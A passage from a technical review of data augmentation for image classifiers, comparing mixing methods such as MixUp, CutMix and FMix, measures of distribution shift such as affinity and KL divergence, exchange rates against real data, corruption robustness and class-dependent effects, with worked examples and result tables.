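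*GenLabel* (2022) works through a case with three points on a line. Class A sits at −1 and 1, and class B at 0. The classifier gives A a probability of $|x|/(2\theta)$, up to a maximum of 1, so its boundary lies at a distance $\theta$ from the centre. Let all mixing weights be equally likely and measure the squared error over both classes. Mixing the middle point with each end gives a total loss of

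$$\tfrac43 (2\theta - 1)^2,$$

which is lowest at $\theta = \tfrac12$, exactly halfway between the classes. Mixing the two ends with each other adds examples labelled A along the whole line, including at 0, where the only real example belongs to B. The loss on these conflicting examples shrinks as the boundary closes in on B, so the best boundary moves inwards. *GenLabel* puts it at $\theta = \tfrac{7}{16}$. Giving the three pairs equal weight, the extra loss comes to $\tfrac43\theta$ and the boundary moves further, to $\tfrac38$. The paper's remedy is to use generative models to relabel mixed points.

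Shimada and colleagues show a similar failure in two dimensions, with classes that wind around each other in spirals. A straight line between two points on one spiral often crosses the other spiral, and MixUp produces a distorted boundary and lower test accuracy.

Like the mirrored arrowheads in the first section, these conflicts count against any version of the minimal-shift account that compares only pictures, since a mix that matches a real example of another class looks realistic. The invariance account explains them more easily, because adding the second example changes the correct answer. Such conflicts are probably less common with photographs. A cat blended with a truck rarely looks like a frog, and there are so many possible pictures that most blends are likely far from every real example. This may be why MixUp works better on photographs than on spirals.

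### What the proofs assume

Mathematical results about mixing tend to cover simplified versions of it. Shimada and colleagues prove an upper bound on Rademacher complexity, the measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. In their bound, mixing replaces the average squared size of the images with

$$C\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert x_i\rVert^2 + (1-C)\,\lVert\bar x\rVert^2, \qquad C = \frac{a+1}{2a+1}.$$

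If the images have an average of zero, the second part is zero and the bound is multiplied by $\sqrt C$, about 0.82 at $a = 1$. Stronger mixing lowers the bound further, and in their experiments a larger $a$ narrowed the gap between training and test error. But the result applies to a classifier that also mixes its test images, whereas ordinary MixUp predicts from clean ones. It also assumes that the original network's complexity grows in a particular way with the size of its inputs. A smaller gap doesn't guarantee a lower test error, as the one-label results at $a = 2$ show.

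Xu, Noy and colleagues (2020), in *WeMix*, look at the cost of mixed labels. They define the bias $\delta_y$ as the largest distance between an input's original label and its augmented one. For an image that really is a cat, a label of 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "truck" is wrong by $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.42$. They prove that after enough training on augmented data alone, the expected loss on clean data exceeds the best possible loss by at most

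$$\frac{\delta_y^2\, G^2}{\mu},$$

where $G$ limits the size of the gradients and $\mu$ describes the shape of the loss. The corresponding limit for training on $n$ clean examples shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log(n)/n$. With enough clean data, then, it falls below the limit for mixed data, much as a fixed bias eventually outweighed the gain from swapping coordinates in the earlier worked example.

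Xu and colleagues conclude that training on clean data is better when the bias is large. But they compare two upper limits on the loss, and a higher limit doesn't prove a higher loss. Their proof also assumes that the loss is smooth and that training can't get stuck at a point where the loss is high and the gradient is zero.

The strangest assumption in Xu and colleagues' theory of MixUp is that mixed inputs have the same distribution as clean ones and only the labels differ. Their theorem therefore accounts only for label error and can't show whether the unnatural images that mixing produces help or harm. One of the remedies they derive is to train on mixed data first and clean data afterwards, which *Data Augmentation Revisited* also recommends, based on experiments.

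Li and colleagues include the content of images in their proof, which makes the earlier example of the aeroplane's nose and tail precise. In their model, each class has two features, and either is enough to identify it. Most images show both features strongly, along with weaker traces of features from other classes, and a small share show only one strongly. All features are at right angles to one another, so learning one never interferes with learning another. The network has three layers and is trained by gradient descent in small steps, and the results hold when the number of classes is large.

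In this model, a network learns only one of the two features for each class under ordinary training, but learns both when features are removed at random. Mixing weakens the features of the original image and adds features from another, so the network has to learn stronger representations that tolerate more noise. CutMix combines removal and mixing, because the pasted rectangle hides part of one image and adds part of another. This could explain why CutMix beats MixUp in the table above, although the patch argument of Harris and colleagues predicts the same order.

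The training loss in this theory keeps the original image's label, so the proof describes one-label mixing, in which the network should ignore the second image as noise. This is close to the invariance account, but one-label mixing is the version that does worse in practice.

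## Can two augmentations shift the data equally and have opposite effects?

They can, as a classifier with two inputs shows. Suppose two equally common classes form round clouds of points in a plane, with means at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and a variance of 1 in each direction. Only the horizontal coordinate helps tell the classes apart. But in a small training sample, the means happen to be $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$, so the vertical coordinate looks informative too.

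A standard linear classifier adds up the coordinates with weights $w = \Sigma^{-1} m$ and picks a class by the sign of the sum. Here $m$ is the estimated mean of the right-hand class and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the points within each class, so a coordinate that varies more gets less weight. With unit variances, $w = (1, 0.5)$. If $\mu = (1, 0)$ is the true mean, the accuracy on new clean points is

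$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top \mu}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25}}\right) \approx 81.4\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A classifier that ignored the vertical coordinate would reach 84.1%, the best possible.

Adding random noise of variance 3 to one coordinate, with fresh noise each time, leaves the estimated means the same but raises that coordinate's variance in the training data from 1 to 4, so its weight falls to a quarter of its original value. Noise on the irrelevant coordinate gives $w = (1, 0.125)$ and raises accuracy to 83.9%. Noise on the relevant coordinate gives $w = (0.25, 0.5)$ and lowers accuracy to 67.3%.

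The shift has the same size in both cases. If the label counts as part of the data, the KL divergence of the clean data from the augmented data is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac14 - 1 + \ln 4\right) \approx 0.32$$

on either axis, and any other measure that treats the axes alike also gives a tie. Bouyahia and colleagues advise keeping this divergence low, but the shift term in their bound is the same for both augmentations and so can't identify the helpful one.

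| Variance of the added noise | KL divergence | Accuracy, noise on irrelevant axis | Accuracy, noise on relevant axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 83.4% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 83.9% | 67.3% |
| 9 | 0.70 | 84.1% | 57.8% |

Noise helps on the irrelevant axis and hurts on the relevant one, and more noise makes either effect larger. A small shift on the relevant axis lowers accuracy, while a shift seven times larger on the irrelevant axis brings the classifier close to its best possible accuracy. Adding noise of variance 3 to both coordinates doubles the divergence to 0.64 but doesn't change accuracy, because both weights shrink by the same factor.

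The gain also depends on error in the means estimated from the training sample, which gives the irrelevant coordinate some weight. If the estimates were exact, the classifier would already be invariant to that coordinate, and noise on either axis would leave the accuracy at 84.1%.

### The same mechanism with many inputs

Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, worked out this mechanism for linear models of any size. Let $X$ be a matrix with one training example in each of its $n$ rows, and $y$ the vector of correct outputs. If an augmentation leaves each example unchanged on average, training with the squared loss on endlessly re-augmented data leads to the weights

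$$\hat\theta = (X^\top X + nC)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where $C$ is the covariance that the augmentation adds, averaged over the training examples. The model gives less weight to directions in which the augmentation varies the data more. In the example above, $C$ has a single entry of 3, on one axis or the other, and the formula gives the same two classifiers up to a constant factor.

Other augmentations differ only in $C$. Random masking sets each input to zero with probability $\beta$ and rescales the rest to keep the average unchanged. This adds variance equal to $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times the input's mean square, a factor of 3 at $\beta = 0.75$ and 1/4 at $\beta = 0.2$.

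Lin and colleagues then studied masking that treats informative and uninformative inputs differently. They proved an upper limit on the model's bias that falls as the informative inputs are masked less than the others. Once the informative inputs are masked more than the others, the limit jumps to the error of a model that always predicts zero. A higher limit doesn't prove that the bias itself rises, but it did rise in a simulation with 128 inputs, only one of which was informative. The simulation masked the other 127 with a fixed probability of 0.2. Masking the informative input more heavily raised the bias and left the variance roughly unchanged. The other 127 inputs accounted for nearly all of the alteration to the data, and that part stayed the same throughout.

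They also describe a large shift that has no effect on classification. Doubling every input moves the whole dataset, but training then halves the model's weights, so it predicts the same labels. More generally, they show that a systematic change does little harm to classification if it preserves the sign of the informative input on average. The same change can do much more harm in regression, where the size of the output matters.

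These results apply to linear models, and the classification results also assume that the informative inputs are independent of the rest. A neural network builds its own features from pixels, so nobody can say in advance which features are informative. Shen et al. (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, studied a two-layer convolutional network and found that augmentation had a related effect on which features it learns, and that this effect was stronger than in linear models.

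### When the reference model prefers the wrong augmentation

In the two-axis example, KL divergence is the same for both augmentations, but affinity differs because it depends on the reference model's mistakes. The reference model with weights $(1, 0.5)$ is right on 76.0% of points with noise on the irrelevant axis and 68.6% of points with noise on the relevant one. The affinities are −5.4 and −12.8 points, so affinity correctly ranks noise on the irrelevant axis higher. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues designed affinity to ignore shifts that don't affect a model's predictions, so this result supports the measure.

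It works only if the reference model relies mainly on the relevant coordinate. Suppose the training sample has a stronger accidental pattern, perhaps because someone photographed one class mostly on sunny days, and the estimated mean is $(1, 1.5)$. The reference model then gives the irrelevant coordinate more weight than the relevant one.

| Reference model's weights | Noise added to | Affinity | Clean accuracy without and with the augmentation |
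|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0.5)$ | irrelevant axis | −5.4 | 81.4% → 83.9% |
| $(1, 0.5)$ | relevant axis | −12.8 | 81.4% → 67.3% |
| $(1, 1.5)$ | irrelevant axis | −8.6 | 71.0% → 82.5% |
| $(1, 1.5)$ | relevant axis | −5.5 | 71.0% → 56.5% |

In the last two rows, affinity is higher for the harmful augmentation. The noise on the irrelevant axis has low affinity because the reference model relies on that axis when it should ignore it, and the augmentation brings a large gain for the same reason. Diversity is higher for the harmful augmentation in the upper pair and for the helpful one in the lower pair, so in each pair the two measures rank the augmentations in opposite orders.

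Marcu and Prügel-Bennett make this argument about real networks. They hold that affinity reflects what the reference model has learned more than the augmentation itself. An augmentation that introduces an unfamiliar artefact gets low affinity, even if training with that artefact would improve the network.

They call the problem data interference and propose an index to measure it. Altering a picture removes information, but it can also add some. Pasting a rectangle over a photograph hides part of the object and creates four new straight edges. Because of those edges, a network that has only seen clean pictures may be more likely to predict a class whose members have straight edges, such as trucks.

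The kinds of mistakes a network makes can hint at which of the two effects is responsible, though the number of mistakes can't. Suppose a network makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 clean photographs and 300 on the same photographs with a square covered. Affinity is −20 points whatever the cause. If the network answers "truck" in 150 of the 200 extra mistakes, the square probably did more than hide content. If the extra mistakes are spread over classes that resemble the hidden object, lost content is the better explanation.

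Marcu and Prügel-Bennett have the same concern about tests that alter images. Researchers cover parts of test images to measure how well a network copes with hidden objects, and distort images to find out whether it relies on shape or texture. The paper argues that both kinds of test introduce artefacts that bias the results, and proposes a fairer measure for hidden objects.

### FMix and MixUp as a counterexample

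Marcu and Prügel-Bennett used MixUp and FMix to test affinity and diversity directly. They calculated both measures on CIFAR-10, with five runs of each experiment. They calculated diversity both with the label of the dominant image and with the usual mixed labels.

| | Affinity | Diversity, dominant label | Diversity, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | −12.58 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| FMix | −25.55 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

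Marcu and Prügel-Bennett rank FMix as the better augmentation, although its lower values on every measure imply that it should be the worse one. This comparison has an advantage over many others because both methods can use the same random mixing weights, and the difficulties that mixed labels cause for diversity apply to both.

*FMix* (Harris, Marcu and colleagues, 2020), another version of the paper that introduced FMix, compared the method with MixUp on several networks. The table shows FMix's test accuracy minus MixUp's, in percentage points.

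| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +0.48 | +2.41 | +0.08 |
| Wide ResNet | −0.22 | +0.94 | +0.25 |
| DenseNet | +0.25 | +0.72 | −0.04 |

The advantage is clear on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, where the affinities were calculated, it is small, and its sign depends on the network. The advantage also depends on how well the competing MixUp model is trained. The original MixUp paper reports 97.3% accuracy for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, 0.7 points more than Harris and colleagues got with the same method.

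Results elsewhere vary even more. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, FMix beat MixUp by 5.5 points, but CutMix beat FMix by 2.7. On full ImageNet, FMix was ahead by 0.5 or 1.5 points, depending on the mixing weights. Those training runs were much shorter than the ones in which other researchers had found larger gains from MixUp and CutMix. On IMDb film reviews, MixUp was ahead by 1.6 points with a convolutional network. Harris and colleagues suggest that blending works better when data are scarce and masking when they are plentiful.

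So the evidence from CIFAR-10 that FMix is the better augmentation is fairly weak. But FMix lowers the reference model's accuracy by twice as much as MixUp does, and training with it gives about the same result or a slightly better one. That is still hard to explain with affinity, and FMix's low diversity can't compensate for its larger shift.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues reported a tendency across many augmentations, mostly single operations, and added MixUp only for comparison. One exceptional pair doesn't refute a tendency, particularly when the accuracies are half a point apart. But it is a reason not to use the two measures to choose between mixing methods without further evidence.

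The pair is less clearly evidence against the minimal-shift account as a whole. Harris and colleagues argue that FMix preserves the data distribution better than MixUp does, because in the autoencoder experiment from the previous section, training on FMix images retained more information about clean images. By that measure, FMix causes the smaller shift and performs better, as the account predicts. Measured by affinity, MixUp causes the smaller shift. The disagreement comes from the choice of measure rather than from rival groups with different data, since Marcu and Prügel-Bennett also co-wrote the FMix paper.

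### Mixing in pictures from another dataset

Another experiment by Marcu and Prügel-Bennett is closer to the two-axis example. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 while mixing in pictures from CIFAR-100, then swapped the roles of the two datasets. They reasoned that this distorts both distributions by the same amount, so any difference in outcome must come from the kind of change.

The added dataset's labels mean nothing in the main task, so the researchers used the one-label form of mixing, in which the network predicts only the label of the picture from the main dataset. They also mixed in FashionMNIST, whose greyscale pictures of clothing look quite unlike those in either CIFAR dataset. The top row of the table gives the accuracy when both pictures come from the main dataset.

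| Pictures mixed in | CIFAR-10, MixUp | CIFAR-10, FMix | CIFAR-100, MixUp | CIFAR-100, FMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 94.18% | 94.36% | 74.68% | 75.75% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 94.70% | 94.80% | 72.36% | 74.80% |
| FashionMNIST | 92.28% | 95.03% | 66.40% | 74.46% |

With MixUp, pictures from CIFAR-100 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.52 points, while pictures from CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.32 points. With FMix, the gain was 0.44 points and the loss was 0.95 points.

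In the FashionMNIST row, the sign of the effect depended on the task only with FMix. Blending in clothing images with FMix raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.67 points and lowered it on CIFAR-100 by 1.29. Blending them in with MixUp lowered accuracy on both datasets, by 1.9 and 8.3 points.

FMix with clothing gives the best CIFAR-10 result in the table, 95.03%, using the pictures that look least like CIFAR-10. The comparison assumes only that grey pictures of clothing are further from colour photographs of animals and vehicles than other colour photographs are, which seems safe for most measures of distance between pictures. It doesn't require two shifts to be equal.

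Invariance is a plausible explanation. FashionMNIST pictures have black backgrounds, so filling an FMix mask with one hides an irregular part of the photograph, much as Cutout hides a square. The rest of the photograph stays intact and its label remains correct. MixUp lays the clothing over the whole photograph and dims every pixel, so the network may have to learn to recognize objects through an overlay that never appears in test images.

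Cross-dataset mixing also removes the ambiguity in one-label mixing about which picture kept its label. When a CIFAR-10 cat is blended with a CIFAR-100 chair, "cat" is the only possible label. The network can in principle become fully invariant to the chair, and its training labels no longer conflict. This could explain the gains on CIFAR-10, but not the losses on CIFAR-100, where the same ambiguity disappears.

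According to two explanations from the previous section, MixUp makes a network behave linearly between training examples or pulls examples towards their average. Both assume that the mixed pictures come from the same distribution. Since mixing across datasets also helps, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett reject both explanations as the source of MixUp's strength. Their experiment shows that the second picture needn't come from the same distribution, but linearity may still contribute in ordinary MixUp, because one-label mixing removes the proportional labels that are meant to encourage it.

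### Were the shifts really equal?

The inference from exchanging the datasets depends on the two shifts being the same size, which Marcu and Prügel-Bennett assumed without measuring. This assumption can easily be false, even though each experiment mixes the same two datasets.

Take two sets of numbers, both normally distributed around zero. The narrow set has a variance of 1 and the wide set a variance of 4. Averaging one random number from each gives a blend with a variance of $(1 + 4)/4 = 1.25$, whichever set counts as the original. The KL divergence of the narrow set from the blend is

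$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{1.25} - 1 + \ln 1.25\right) \approx 0.01,$$

while for the wide set it is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{4}{1.25} - 1 + \ln \tfrac{1.25}{4}\right) \approx 0.52.$$

The same blend lies about 45 times further from the wide set. CIFAR-100 is probably more varied than CIFAR-10, since it has a hundred classes, so mixing could move it further than it moves CIFAR-10. If so, the minimal-shift account would predict the asymmetry observed in the experiment.

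A similar argument defends affinity. A model that separates a hundred classes often relies on small differences between them, and a second picture laid over the first may obscure those differences. If so, the reference model for CIFAR-100 would lose more accuracy on the mixed images, and the larger measured shift would accompany the worse result.

CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training pictures per class as CIFAR-10, so a network has fewer chances to learn what a class looks like under the clutter. The same clutter could do more damage simply because the task is harder. An augmentation's effect would still depend on the problem, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues mention a simpler example of this: Cutout is useful on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. But the experiment can't distinguish an effect of task difficulty from an effect of the shift's direction.

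The researchers compared accuracies but did not measure invariance by checking whether the networks trained on CIFAR-10 had become less sensitive to added clutter than those trained on CIFAR-100. Learned invariance is therefore a reasonable but untested explanation for the results.

Chance is a smaller concern. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the five runs per setting, MixUp's gain on CIFAR-10 is about 2.7 standard errors and its loss on CIFAR-100 is about 4.7. The losses are well supported and the gains are probably real, but two of the three gains are around half a point, and all three are measured against mixing within the same dataset, not against training without mixing.

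Marcu and Prügel-Bennett make the wider claim that the specifics of a shift could matter more than its magnitude. The linear theory, in which the magnitude can be held exactly fixed, therefore supports this claim better than their exchange of datasets does. Their result with FMix and clothing is stronger evidence than the exchange because it requires only a ranking of the shifts.

### Why magnitude still carries information

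Kua and Song (2026) found in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* that the size of a shift is still informative about generated images. They trained four kinds of image generator on six datasets, two of them medical, and added the output to the training sets of four kinds of classifier. They trained each generator only on the classifier's training data, so it couldn't add knowledge from elsewhere.

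Their measure of shift is the total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Nobody can calculate it directly for images, but a classifier provides a lower limit. For any classifier $f$, the error rates on real data $P$ and generated data $G$ satisfy

$$\big| R_P(f) - R_G(f) \big| \le d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, G).$$

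If a classifier is wrong on 10% of real images and 30% of generated ones, the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.2. Kua and Song estimated this kind of lower limit from their own classifiers. On five of the six datasets, generators with a larger lower limit tended to help less. Classifiers that were already accurate also had less to gain, and on the two CIFAR datasets the most accurate kind of classifier gained the least.

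If augmented data replaces the generated data in the inequality, the left-hand side becomes the size of the affinity, expressed as a fraction. Affinity therefore gives a lower bound on the total variation distance. In the two-axis example, the true distance is about 0.32 for both augmentations, but the original reference model's affinities give lower bounds of only 0.05 and 0.13. The bounds differ because the two shifts change the model's accuracy by different amounts. On CIFAR-10, the lower bounds are about 0.26 for FMix and 0.13 for MixUp, but these don't establish which of the two moves the data further.

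The trend Kua and Song found is also compatible with the invariance account. Their generators differ in both the kind and size of their errors. The variational autoencoder produces blurry images, and its FID on CIFAR-10 was 113.9, while the other three generators scored 11.0 or less. Blur removes detail that a classifier may need, so this generator could be poor because its images are far from the real ones, because they lack that detail, or both. Ordinary augmentation matched most of the largest gains from generated images when the classifiers trained for the same number of steps.

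## How do the amount of training data and the test conditions change the answer?

Most of the experiments so far used a single training set size and tested on clean images from the same source as the training data. Changing either the training set size or the test images can reverse which of two augmentations works better.

### The exchange rate

Geiping and colleagues measured the value of augmentations in units of real data. They trained ResNet-18 networks on between 1,000 and 192,000 images from CINIC-10, with and without augmentation, and fitted a power law to the accuracies:

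$$f(x) = a x^{-c} + b.$$

Here $x$ is the number of real images, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that differ between augmentations. With $f_{\text{ref}}$ as the curve for networks trained without augmentation, the exchange rate is

$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) - x,$$

the number of extra real images that would give the same accuracy gain as the augmentation. Suppose accuracy without augmentation is $1 - 20/\sqrt{x}$, so that 10,000 images give 80% and 40,000 give 90%. An augmentation that reaches 90% with 10,000 images is then worth 30,000 extra ones.

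Geiping and colleagues combined flips and crops with TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation from a list of 14 to each image. According to their fitted curves, the combination was most useful at 50,000 real images, where it helped as much as adding about 100,000 more. Its benefit then fell quickly as the dataset grew. Horizontal flips alone helped less on small datasets but kept helping up to about 350,000 images.

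The figure of 100,000 lies within the measured range, because it comes from comparing the augmented networks with networks trained on 150,000 clean images. The figure of 350,000 is an extrapolation, because the researchers had only 193,523 training images after removing duplicates and images that also appear in CIFAR-10. Other formulas for the curve gave the same broad pattern, but one changed the value of perspective distortions, so the point where flips stop helping is very uncertain.

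The exchange rate is imprecise even within the measured range. For 48,000 real images, the researchers also calculated ratios by interpolating between measured accuracies. A ratio of 2 means that 48,000 augmented images are as good as 96,000 clean ones. TrivialAugment with flips and crops has a ratio of 4.00, or 144,000 extra images, well above the 100,000 from the fitted curves. Several other strong augmentations also have a ratio of exactly 4.00, which is probably the highest this method can give, since it equals the size of the largest clean training set divided by 48,000.

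Geiping and colleagues conclude that varied but unrealistic augmentations help on small datasets and hurt on large ones. This matches the earlier example of swapping coordinates, which helped only while $d^2$ was below $2/n$. Their finding is some of the better evidence that a shift does harm. But a shrinking gain doesn't prove this, because the network also learns more of the invariance from a larger dataset without augmentation.

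The amount of training may matter too. Every network trained for 60,000 steps, which is 160 passes over 48,000 images but only 40 over 192,000. A strong augmentation may need more passes. Varying the number of steps changed the exchange rates but not the overall pattern.

Whether horizontal flips help or hurt depends on the task. They had a ratio of 1.88 on CINIC-10 but 0.16 on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters, where a network trained on 48,000 images with flips did about as well as one trained on 7,700 without them. As with the mirrored arrowheads, the direction of a letter helps to identify it.

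Vertical flips on CINIC-10 had a ratio of 1.25. They helped as much as 12,000 extra images would, compared with 42,000 for horizontal flips. This fits the first section's point that turning trucks upside down may teach a useful invariance but help little.

### One fixed copy or many

Geiping and colleagues also replaced each of 48,000 images with a fixed number of altered versions made before training. The table shows the resulting ratios on CINIC-10. An asterisk marks an extrapolated value.

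| Altered versions per image | Horizontal flips | TrivialAugment with flips and crops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 1.98 |
| 8 | 1.84 | 2.86 |
| 16 | 1.85 | 3.71 |
| New version each time | 1.88 | 4.00* |

Replacing every image with a single TrivialAugment version had about the same effect as removing 30% of the dataset. The number of examples stays the same in this case, so the first row mostly shows the harm from the distribution shift. With four versions per image, the same augmentation helped almost as much as doubling the dataset.

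Affinity can't explain why the ratio for TrivialAugment rises from 0.70 to about 4, because affinity is the same in every row of a column. Affinity was also the same for static and dynamic augmentation in the comparison by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues.

The gain from random flips stops growing early because an image has only two versions, and two random flips give the same version half the time. When the researchers paired every image with its mirror image exactly once, the ratio was 1.89, so a mirrored copy was worth nearly as much as a new photograph. An upside-down copy was worth about a third as much as a new photograph.

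### Testing on different images

The first section distinguished keeping augmented data near the training data from bringing it nearer to the test data. To see the difference, Geiping and colleagues tested their CINIC-10 networks on two other datasets. CIFAR-10 has the same classes, but its creators processed the images slightly differently. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted images, here at medium severity. The table again gives ratios for 48,000 real images.

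| Augmentation | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Vertical flips | 1.25 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | no limit |
| AugMix with flips and crops | 3.74 | 9.01* | no limit |
| TrivialAugment with flips and crops | 4.00* | 7.60* | no limit |

AugMix overlays several differently transformed copies of an image. "No limit" means that, according to the fitted curve, no amount of extra clean CINIC-10 data would match the augmentation. For example, if accuracy on corrupted images levels off at 70% without augmentation and an augmented network reaches 75%, the exchange rate has no finite value. For TrivialAugment with flips and crops, the rate stopped being finite at about 3,000 real images. The level at which the curve flattens is an extrapolation, but the networks trained on up to 192,000 clean images did not match the strong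 augmentations either.

The effect of blur augmentation depends on the test data. It lowers accuracy on CINIC-10, but on CIFAR-10-C, which contains blurred images, it raises accuracy more than any amount of extra clean data. The minimal-shift account fails here (see the first section).

Replacing each image with one fixed TrivialAugment version, with flips and crops, beat any amount of clean data on CIFAR-10-C. On CINIC-10, this replacement had about the same effect as losing 30% of the data. It adds no examples, so a larger dataset can't explain the gain on CIFAR-10-C. The network may have learned to tolerate distortion, or the training images may have become more like the test images.

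Neither learned invariance nor a small distribution shift easily explains why flips do so badly on CIFAR-10-C. Extra clean training images probably add little accuracy on corrupted images, so even a small loss of accuracy would be equivalent to losing many training images.

### Does the augmentation have to resemble the corruption?

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied whether such gains extend to corruptions unlike the augmentation (*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*). They first trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one type of transformation at a time and tested them on images with motion blur. No network had trained on motion blur, but the ones trained with geometric transformations did much better than a network trained on clean images. Colour changes gave no gain. Geometric transformations probably helped because the training method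 overlaid several transformed copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies look like blur.

To measure resemblance, they described each transformation $t$ by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a reference network:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big],$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the layer's response to image $x$. They then compared two distances between an augmentation and a corruption. One is the distance between their average positions in this space. The other, the minimal sample distance, uses only the closest of many randomly drawn augmentations:

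$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A}\,\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert,$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 augmentations and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption.

Suppose a corruption is at 10 on a number line. A broad augmentation produces 10 one time in 20 and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.5, so the distance between averages is 9.5, but its minimal sample distance is zero. A narrow augmentation that always produces 6 is at distance 4 by both measures, so it is closer to the corruption than the broad one when comparing averages but farther by minimal sample distance.

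Mintun and colleagues tested 512 combinations of nine basic transformations on CIFAR-10-C. The minimal sample distance had a rank correlation with test error above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, while the distance between averages correlated poorly with error. In another experiment, they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which adds isolated bright or dark pixels. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

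Only a small share of the augmented examples needs to resemble the test data, and adding dissimilar ones does little harm. This is evidence against the claim that augmentation works by reducing the overall distance to the test distribution. It fits the invariance account better, since a network may need only a few examples to learn to ignore a distortion.

However, what the network learns is fairly specific. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like the existing ones. They set the severities so that a network trained with standard augmentation made about as many errors on the new corruptions as on the existing ones. They did this for both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which has corrupted ImageNet pictures. The table shows the error rates.

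| Training | CIFAR-10-C | New CIFAR-10 corruptions | ImageNet-C | New ImageNet corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 27.0% | 27.1% | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.3% | 56.6% |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of each picture. Its advantage over standard training on ImageNet fell from 8.8 points to 1.1. AugMix, which produces a wider range of images, kept more of its advantage. The figures depend on the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten new ImageNet corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been almost no better than standard training.

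Mintun and colleagues also tested published pretrained versions of five robust networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation. One, trained with weak supervision, had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the new corruptions. A small vision transformer had a lower error on the new corruptions (41.1%) than on ImageNet-C (44.5%). The five networks didn't consistently do worse on the new corruptions, so those corruptions don't seem to be harder in general.

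These results are from 2021, and today's pretrained models are much larger. Pretraining can also reduce the benefit of augmentation, as it did in Marian and colleagues' experiments with object detectors.

Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, tried to prepare networks for unforeseen corruptions by sampling as randomly as possible from simple families of image transformations. The thesis reports trade-offs between accuracy and robustness to corruption. It also gives an example of limited invariance, in which training with rotations of up to 10 degrees may not make a classifier robust to larger ones.

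Mintun and colleagues' results suggest that how much augmentation helps depends on how closely the test corruptions resemble it. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still calls augmentation a "dominant direction" in research on corruption robustness and describes its benefits as consistent.

### Gains for some classes and losses for others

An augmentation that raises average accuracy can lower accuracy on some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops. They varied the smallest share of the image a crop could keep, from 100% (no cropping) down to 8%. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

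Crops seem to preserve the label for some classes but not others. When six pretrained networks were tested on crops of different sizes, accuracy began to fall, on average, once less than about 30% of the picture remained. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy started to fall at around 50%. The usefulness of an invariance can therefore vary between classes within the same task.

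The effect can carry over to other tasks. The researchers reused their ImageNet networks to identify species in iNaturalist, a dataset with 10,000 classes, keeping the pretrained layers fixed and training only a new linear classifier. Cropping during the ImageNet training cut accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%.

Differences in how well augmentation preserves each class's labels can't fully explain why it affects some classes more than others, because weight decay and dropout also affected classes unequally. Weight decay pushes a network's parameters towards zero, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Neither changes the training images or teaches invariance to a chosen transformation.

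Some of the reported harm also comes from the labels. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis with corrected labels that allow several right answers for each picture. The 50 worst-affected classes lost 5% accuracy by the original labels but only 1% by the corrected ones. For "barn spider", accuracy by the corrected labels was highest with the strongest crops.

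Other losses were real. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". Since ImageNet also has a "wheel" class, the network learns to label some pictures of wheels "car". In the most affected classes, about 53% of confusions were between similar objects, such as a violin and a cello, 21% were between objects that often appear together, and 16% were between classes with almost the same meaning. The remaining 10% were between unrelated classes, such as "bath towel" and "pillow".

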